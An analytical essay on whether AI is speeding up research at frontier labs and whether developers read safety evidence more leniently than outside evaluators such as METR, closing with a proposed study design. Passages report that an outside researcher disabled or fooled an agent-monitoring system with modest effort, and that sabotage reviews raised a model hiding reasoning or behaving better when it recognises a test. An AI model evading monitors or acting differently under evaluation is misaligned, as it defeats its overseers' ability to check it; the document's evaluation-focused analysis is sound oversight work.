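Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes half of the work ten times faster. That half now takes 5 days and the other half still takes 50, so the project takes 55 days and goes only about 1.8 times faster. In general, if AI makes a share p of the work k times faster, the whole goes faster by a factor of

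1/((1 − p) + p/k).

Even an AI that did half the work instantly would only double the overall speed. This follows from Amdahl's law, which comes from computing.

The same reasoning works for Anthropic's index, if its percentages stand for shares of the time the work would take without AI. Suppose AI makes the 26% that it leads ten times faster and leaves the bottom 9% unchanged. The overall speedup depends on the 65% in the middle, where AI collaborates. Research as a whole goes about 1.8 times as fast if that work goes 1.5 times as fast, and about 2.3 times as fast if it goes twice as fast. Knowing the 26% that made the headlines is therefore not enough to tell whether Anthropic's research has doubled in speed, without also knowing how much time AI saves on the work it doesn't lead.

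Both companies report bottlenecks of this kind. At Anthropic, people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it says computing power is another limit. In August its researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

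Amdahl's law also gives a reason to worry about a modest speed-up. If AI makes half of the work ten times faster, the overall speed-up is 1.8-fold, and extending that to 90% of the work raises it to 5.3-fold. A company's overall speed-up could therefore stay below twofold for a long time and then pass it quickly once AI could do the work that had been limiting the overall pace.

### Public claims of speed and verdicts on thresholds

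In a June essay, Anthropic claimed that AI "already makes Anthropic move much faster". Two months later, the company judged that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. Both statements can be true, because the essay is mostly about how much Anthropic's staff get done, while the later judgment is about how fast AI improves.

Whether the numbers also agree depends on how much progress relies on researchers' work. In the earlier model, making researchers s times as fast speeds up progress by s^a. If a is 0.5, the fourfold gain in Anthropic's staff poll would exactly double the pace of progress. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat less than fourfold, so we would expect a pace just short of about double. But if a is 0.7, even a threefold gain would more than double the pace, and the poll would be hard to reconcile with the verdict. Nobody has measured a well enough to rule out the higher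 value. Also, research that went faster in March may not show up in a finished model until much later.

OpenAI's two statements come closer to conflicting. In August it judged that its updated Sol model was below the High threshold, the level of a strong mid-career engineer assisting each researcher. A month later it announced that it had an automated research intern. Both statements can be true, because an intern who often needs help is less useful than an experienced engineer. The researchers may also have been using newer models than Sol by then. But each OpenAI researcher has on average the equivalent of about three agents working full-time, and several interns might together help as much as one good engineer. OpenAI hasn't published a way to convert the help of several interns into that of one engineer.

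The companies' leaders have been more alarmed in public than the verdicts suggest. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning about the dangers of faster progress at the same time as the intern announcement. He called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. According to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, was beginning to emerge.

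These warnings are mostly about where AI is heading, while a verdict is about whether a model has already reached a defined level, so someone can consistently think that a model hasn't crossed a threshold and that the industry should slow down. But if a company's leaders want to slow down before any model crosses the threshold for AI research, they need an earlier warning than that threshold provides.

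### Readings by outsiders

Some outsiders see self-promotion in the companies' claims. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, who said Anthropic's account contained some marketing "and a lot of very sincere beliefs". The figures could be inaccurate even if the beliefs are sincere. But Anthropic published the main objections to its own numbers, including that lines of code are a weak measure, and it probably would have left those out if it only wanted to advertise.

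In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked at the rapid succession of Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos. He thought Anthropic might be at the start of an acceleration but that it was too early to tell. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a LessWrong post about the same period, has a more alarmed tone. It argues that Anthropic seems to have made about half a year's normal progress in two months, and raises the question of whether a faster trend has begun.

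Taken literally, that would be three times the usual pace. But two months is about the time between two releases, and a company can release an unusually good model for reasons other than automated research, such as a larger training run. The next few models would have to keep up the same pace to show a faster trend, and even then the cause would be uncertain. Todd's caution fits the evidence better, although waiting for more models means any warning would come late.

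Others see the automation itself as a warning sign, whether or not progress has already sped up. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow this work. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* argues that AI is about to move even faster because it now helps build its successors. Chan and colleagues describe the feedback loop behind this fear, in which AI systems improve software, which yields better AI systems that make further improvements. They note that limited computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could weaken the loop, but think at least some speed-up is plausible.

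METR has seen more evidence than most outsiders because the companies gave it non-public information about how they use agents. In its progress report for March to June 2026, METR confirmed that agents did significant engineering work inside AI companies. Where results were easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgment. In the same period, METR also published a survey, observational evidence and economic modeling of how far AI automates research or software engineering, so companies are no longer the only source of such data.

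### What outsiders can't check

Outsiders can redo the arithmetic in the companies' reports, but they can't see the records that would show which lines of code Claude wrote, how Anthropic's models rated a particular project, or which of OpenAI's tasks had an uncertain outcome. They also can't see the records behind the capability index Anthropic uses to judge whether progress has sped up. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted the index from Epoch's public one but draws mostly on internal benchmarks, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

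Chan and colleagues propose a set of measures that would show more in combination than any one does alone. The companies have already published figures related to several of them:

| Proposed measure | What it could help show | Nearest published figure |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Which human tasks hold up the rest | At Anthropic, reading all of their agents' output would take non-technical staff half a week |
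| Capital's share of research spending | Whether spending is moving from staff to computing | The median OpenAI researcher uses over $600 of AI a day at customer prices |
| How a company divides its computing power | Whether safety research is keeping up | About 6% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI R&D went to safety work in one week of July |
| Attempts by AI to subvert the research process | Whether people still control their agents | Anthropic's monitor blocked about one agent decision in 47,000 in August |

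The published figures are only rough proxies. A monitor might block very few decisions because the agents behave well or because it misses most of their bad behavior. The 6% figure covers a single week, and Anthropic itself calls it conservative and warns that some safety research needs people more than computing power.

Chan and colleagues suggest reporting commercially sensitive data to governments confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company and monitor measures such as the index, with about the same access as its own risk assessment teams.

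METR has already tried something similar. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors agents, and managed to disable or fool it with modest effort. The software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also read the researcher's notes. Companies can read current models' reasoning, so those models would find it much harder to disable or fool the software. None of this would have been visible in the share of decisions the software blocks.

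## Whether developers read the evidence more leniently

A developer that finds its new model dangerous may have to delay it or pay for stronger safeguards, so it may read test results more leniently than outsiders do. This leniency could take several forms. The developer could publish a lower estimate of what its model can do. It could accept the same estimate as outsiders but give a milder verdict, judging the model further from danger. It could also agree with them about the verdict but overstate what its evidence shows.

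Overconfidence of that last kind belongs in the test, although it isn't strictly leniency because both sides infer the same risk. Developers' safety reports usually reach a reassuring conclusion, so a developer that overrates its evidence errs on the side of reassurance. That error will matter when the same kind of evidence has to support a less clear-cut conclusion.

The testable claim is that when a developer and an outside evaluator answer the same question from the same evidence and disagree, the developer reaches the milder conclusion well over half the time. If outside evaluators reach the milder conclusion about as often, the claim is false. These conditions exclude many comparisons. OpenAI's "below High" and METR's "not Critical" are answers to different questions about GPT-5.6 Sol, and two published time horizons may differ only because the two sides scored cheating differently.

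### The published pairs

OpenAI and METR both assessed GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Sol, and both reached reassuring conclusions about all three. Their conclusions aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI judged whether each model reached OpenAI's High threshold, while METR considered more extreme abilities. OpenAI claimed more than METR did about Sol, but METR's reassurance about the two earlier models went further in one respect, because it also covered the models likely to come next.

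Anthropic's risk reports allow a closer comparison, because METR reviewed Anthropic's arguments and saw unpublished material behind them. Two of these reports assess sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged this risk to be very low, though not fully negligible, for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR wrote that it agreed the risk was "low". Because METR presented its view as agreement, the missing "very" is only weak evidence of a harsher verdict.

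METR objected more clearly to the argument. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the claim was vague about which tasks it covered and did not apply to simple reasoning about misaligned goals or being tested. Anthropic's conclusions about the model's tendencies, and about how reliably people could monitor it, might therefore be overconfident.

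Anthropic and METR also agreed on the verdict of the February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which put the risk at "very low but not negligible". But METR considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It worried most that the model might recognize a test and behave better during it. METR had also noticed some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment missed. It was more confident in the verdict because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. In the spring, METR reviewed the case on automated research, accepting the verdict but calling the evidence inadequate.

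The newest case is harder to classify. In its August risk report, which covered models up to July 15, Anthropic concluded that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of progress. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic invited METR to examine that claim, and METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

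These two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because METR had three more months of data and measured something different. In August, Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR compared present progress with past progress and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without it would be about 1.18 times the old one, and 1.9/1.18 is about 1.6. METR's October figures are thus roughly compatible with Anthropic's August statement, although the 80% share is uncertain and AI already helped somewhat in the earlier period.

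Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 estimated the acceleration at 1.7 times, while METR estimated 1.9. According to Infobae, METR explained that its figure included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic's estimate is within METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic then changed its verdict, telling prospective investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold in its safety policy. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold.

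| Case | Same question? | Lower estimate | Milder verdict | METR's view of the developer's argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | No | No comparable figures | Both reassuring; METR also covered near-future models | Not reviewed |
| Opus 4 and 4.1, sabotage (October 2025) | Yes | No figures | Anthropic by one word, though METR called it agreement | Possibly overconfident in places |
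| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | No | No comparable figures | Both reassuring; METR also covered the next six months | Not reviewed |
| Opus 4.6, sabotage (February–March 2026) | Yes | No figures | Neither | Several weak claims |
| Opus 4.6, automated research (February–May 2026) | Yes | No figures | Neither | Inadequate for the verdict |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June–July 2026) | No | No comparable figures | OpenAI claimed more, but on a different threshold | Not reviewed |
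| Anthropic's pace of progress (August–November 2026) | Partly | Anthropic, using fewer models | Anthropic in August, on older evidence | Not graded in this assessment |

The table is incomplete. METR's *Updates* also lists a September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 and reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. The UK AI Security Institute has no row because its findings in OpenAI's system card for Sol describe how the model cheated and include no threshold verdict to compare with OpenAI's.

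In none of these seven cases did a developer clearly reach a milder verdict than an outside evaluator on the same question from the same evidence. They consistently differed on how well the arguments supported the verdicts. In all three reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion, or something very close to it, but found parts of the reasoning too weak.

### How many cases would it take?

A sign test is the simplest way to check whether a one-sided pattern could be luck. It ignores cases in which the two sides agree. For the rest, it assumes that the developer and the outsider are equally likely to be the milder one, as if someone had tossed a coin. The chance that all n cases go the same way, in either direction, is then

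2 × (1/2)ⁿ.

If all the differences go the same way, the p-value is 0.06 for five cases and 0.03 for six. Researchers conventionally require a p-value below 0.05, so six cases would be enough only if there were no exceptions.

The table falls far short of that. If we count the missing "very" and the August verdict as differences, developers were milder in both cases, but two differences would point the same way by chance half the time. The three reviews that found Anthropic's arguments too weak would all point the same way by chance a quarter of the time.

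Six out of six would also be weaker evidence than the formula implies, because the cases aren't independent. METR is the outside reader in all of them, and two concern the same model. If METR is stricter than most readers, developers will look more lenient in every comparison, even if they read the evidence fairly. If six cases came from two pairs of organizations, and each pair always differed in the same direction, the six cases would amount to two coin tosses, and all six would agree half the time by chance.

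A coin toss is a poor model of a review anyway, because METR's reviews have headings for analytical rigor and areas of disagreement, and a conscientious reviewer will usually find something to put under them. Reviewers are also unlikely to criticize a safety argument for claiming too little. To learn whether three critical reviews out of three is unusual, we would need to see how METR reviews safety arguments by people with nothing to gain from them.

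Bowman and colleagues published an internal review by two Anthropic employees alongside METR's. Both sets of reviewers had the job of finding faults, so a systematic comparison of their objections would show the effect of being an outsider more clearly than comparing METR with Bowman and colleagues does. This would require no new experiment. One report would be far too few, but Anthropic could publish both kinds of review for other reports.

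A small sample can hide a real bias or suggest a false one. If developers gave the milder reading in three-quarters of the cases where the two sides differed, the first six differences would all point that way only about 18% of the time. A sign test would need about 30 independent differences to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of that size.

### How access and publication terms affect the record

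Outside evaluators publish under agreements with the companies they evaluate, and those agreements could remove the disagreements the test depends on. Suppose developers and evaluators differ in 20 cases, and the evaluator is harsher in 12 of them. If developers block publication of half of those 12, the public record will contain six cases in which the evaluator was harsher and eight in which the developer was, so developers will look stricter.

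OpenAI could have softened METR's statements on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Sol, because it had the right to approve them. METR says the review was meant only to protect confidential information and intellectual property, and that METR changed neither its conclusions nor its tone in response. This is good evidence that OpenAI didn't soften these two statements. But it doesn't show whether the need for approval influenced METR's first draft, or what would have happened if METR had found something alarming.

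Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted better terms for METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. They could redact their own non-public information but had no right to approve the public report. However, any of them could have withdrawn before approving that information, without readers knowing. METR also disclosed that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected the process. One reader commented on the post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

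That seems right, and it would make outside readings milder. The table would then understate how lenient developers are, because the outsiders in it would be somewhat lenient too.

Exchanges before publication can also narrow the gap. During the 2025 sabotage review, METR asked for more evidence, which led to several revisions of both Anthropic's report and METR's review. This probably improved both documents, but the published versions don't show how much the two sides disagreed at first. METR avoided this problem in 2026 by reviewing the original reports separately from the corrected ones. The reviews of the originals are therefore better for counting disagreements.

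Anthropic redacted much more of the November assessment than of the earlier reports. METR submitted about 100 pages, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material, but outsiders can't check how it drew those conclusions from the evidence. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of applying its safety policy, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap.

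The argument is plausible, since a description of what speeds up research would help a competitor. Anthropic could also make it about almost any good evidence on this subject. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would let an outsider compare the full report with the public one. A government evaluator could make the same comparison by reading the full report confidentially.

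Evaluators also depend on what developers tell them. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. METR did not verify this. The assurance was useful, but METR's conclusion relies on it, so any agreement between METR and OpenAI is not fully independent.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese developers. The list therefore includes no evaluation of an OpenAI or Anthropic model done without the company's involvement, so nobody can use it to check whether METR judges these companies more harshly when it works independently of them.

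METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. It does receive model access and free use of models, some of which supports its own research and engineering. Its donations may create the opposite bias, since an organization funded to study a danger may more easily believe in it. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to track recursive self-improvement. There is no evidence that this has affected a verdict, but it would be unfair to examine only the developers' motives.

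What developers choose to publish also distorts comparisons between them. The table has three critical reviews for Anthropic and none for OpenAI, largely because Anthropic wrote out its arguments and gave them to METR. Reviewers have much less to criticize when a company publishes a short verdict without an argument, so counting objections would penalize the more open company.

### The case for expecting leniency, and the replies

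Incentives could make a safety report too reassuring even if every sentence in it is accurate. The people who write it decide which evidence to include, which odd results to investigate and when to stop looking, and each of these choices could lean slightly towards the answer their employer wants. Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6 shows how this might happen, since the company followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk.

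Developers have a lot of money at stake. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest such offering ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Each company also decides for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold that would slow the company down.

thezvi, who expects companies to find ways around inconvenient thresholds, makes a more specific complaint about Anthropic's August risk report. At several points, thezvi writes, the report essentially concedes versions of his objections and then leaves its conclusions as they were. This is a charge of overconfidence, and it resembles what METR found in the earlier reports. He also notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who help choose the company's board, had the authority to request an external review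 of the report but had not used it.

Some incentives, however, favor a more alarming reading. A company that is raising money benefits from looking powerful, and investors might welcome the news that AI has doubled the pace of its research. A company can also face legal claims if it hides a known risk from investors in its prospectus. Zinner reports that Anthropic first warned in its filings that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and then announced that it had. Legal caution might explain these statements as well as scientific judgment does, so the same company could have reasons to sound more worried in a prospectus than in a system card.

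Developers' best reply is that they know more. They see unreleased models, internal incidents and how their staff use AI all day, so their milder verdict might be better informed. One test of this reply is whether outsiders reach the same verdict when they get the same information. The spring review of Opus 4.6 gives the reply little support. METR saw private material from Anthropic but attributes its agreement with Anthropic's verdict to evidence that emerged after the release, including METR's own test results and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field.

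In the autumn, access to internal data made the outsiders more worried, but it moved them closer to what Anthropic had already published. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September system card for Opus 5.5. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. This is evidence against the view that developers always give the mildest reading, but the comparison isn't fair, because the outsiders had made their forecasts without the internal data.

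METR writes that even with access, researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine the evidence, and NDTV reports some disagreement within METR's team. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is far wider than the gap between its estimate of 1.9 and Anthropic's 1.7. With evidence this ambiguous, two researchers at the same organization could differ more than the two organizations did.

A second reply is that developers sometimes choose the stricter classification as a precaution. OpenAI treated its updated Sol as High in biology without claiming that any one test proved the danger. Anthropic prepared the safeguards for the AI R&D-4 threshold but maintained that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. In August, rud.is reports, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The November determination relied on models that Anthropic had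 not yet built.

These examples show that developers don't always wait for proof. They are weaker evidence of what a developer would do when caution meant a major sacrifice. Anthropic had already met the security standard that AI R&D-4 would have required, so acting as if Opus 4.6 had crossed that threshold added relatively little burden. A better test of the reply would be a case in which the evidence was just as ambiguous but the stricter classification delayed an important product.

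Outside evaluators are not always stricter than developers. METR discounted the upper end of its own time horizon interval for Claude Opus 4.5, and its standard treatment of cheating usually gives the lowest time horizon of the available options.

### A study that could settle it

The published cases mix up the reader, the question, the evidence and the date. An experiment could separate them:

1. The organizers assemble files on a set of models, with scored runs, transcripts, survey answers and usage records. They remove all names and verdicts.
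2. Before anyone reads a file, the organizers fix one rule for scoring cheating, one way to use the margin of error and one threshold in one wording.
3. Developers' employees, outside evaluators and specialists who work for neither read the same files separately. Each first gives the probability that a model of that date has reached the threshold, then reads the file and gives a new probability and a verdict.
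4. The organizers tell a random half of the developers' employees that the model comes from their own company, and the other half that it comes from a competitor.

The change between a reader's two probabilities measures how much weight they gave the evidence, which is where METR and Anthropic have differed most. The random labels distinguish loyalty from expertise. If employees are more lenient only when they think the model is their employer's, that would strongly support the incentive argument. If they are equally lenient about a competitor's model, their experience of working with AI is a better explanation. The models would have to be invented or disguised, since people would recognize their own, and the organizers would have to tell participants about the deception afterward.

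If readers' probabilities for one file typically vary by 20 percentage points around their group's average, the study would need about 63 readers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between them. Having each reader assess several files would reduce that number, but not in proportion to the number of files, because the same person's answers tend to be similar.

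A milder reading isn't necessarily a mistake, so the organizers would also want to know who was right. For past models, later evidence may show whether they could do what the threshold describes. Each reader's error could then be

(p − x)²,

where p is the probability they gave and x is 1 if the model had reached the threshold and 0 if it hadn't. Someone who gave 10% to a model that had reached it scores 0.81, and someone who gave 40% scores 0.36. If developers' employees were milder and also had lower errors, their leniency would be a sign of better judgment. Thresholds that depend on a company's overall pace would be harder to score, since people might still disagree years later about what caused the pace.

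A serious weakness of this kind of experiment is that no product launch depends on the answer, so it doesn't reproduce the pressure that the incentive argument is about. To include that pressure, developers and evaluators could each judge the same question from an agreed set of evidence before a release, deposit their sealed verdicts with a third party, and publish both afterward regardless of the result. METR lists 11 evaluations done in partnership with developers between August 2024 and September 2026, or about five a year. At that rate, collecting 30 differences would take about six years even if the two sides differed every time, so the plan would need other evaluators besides METR.
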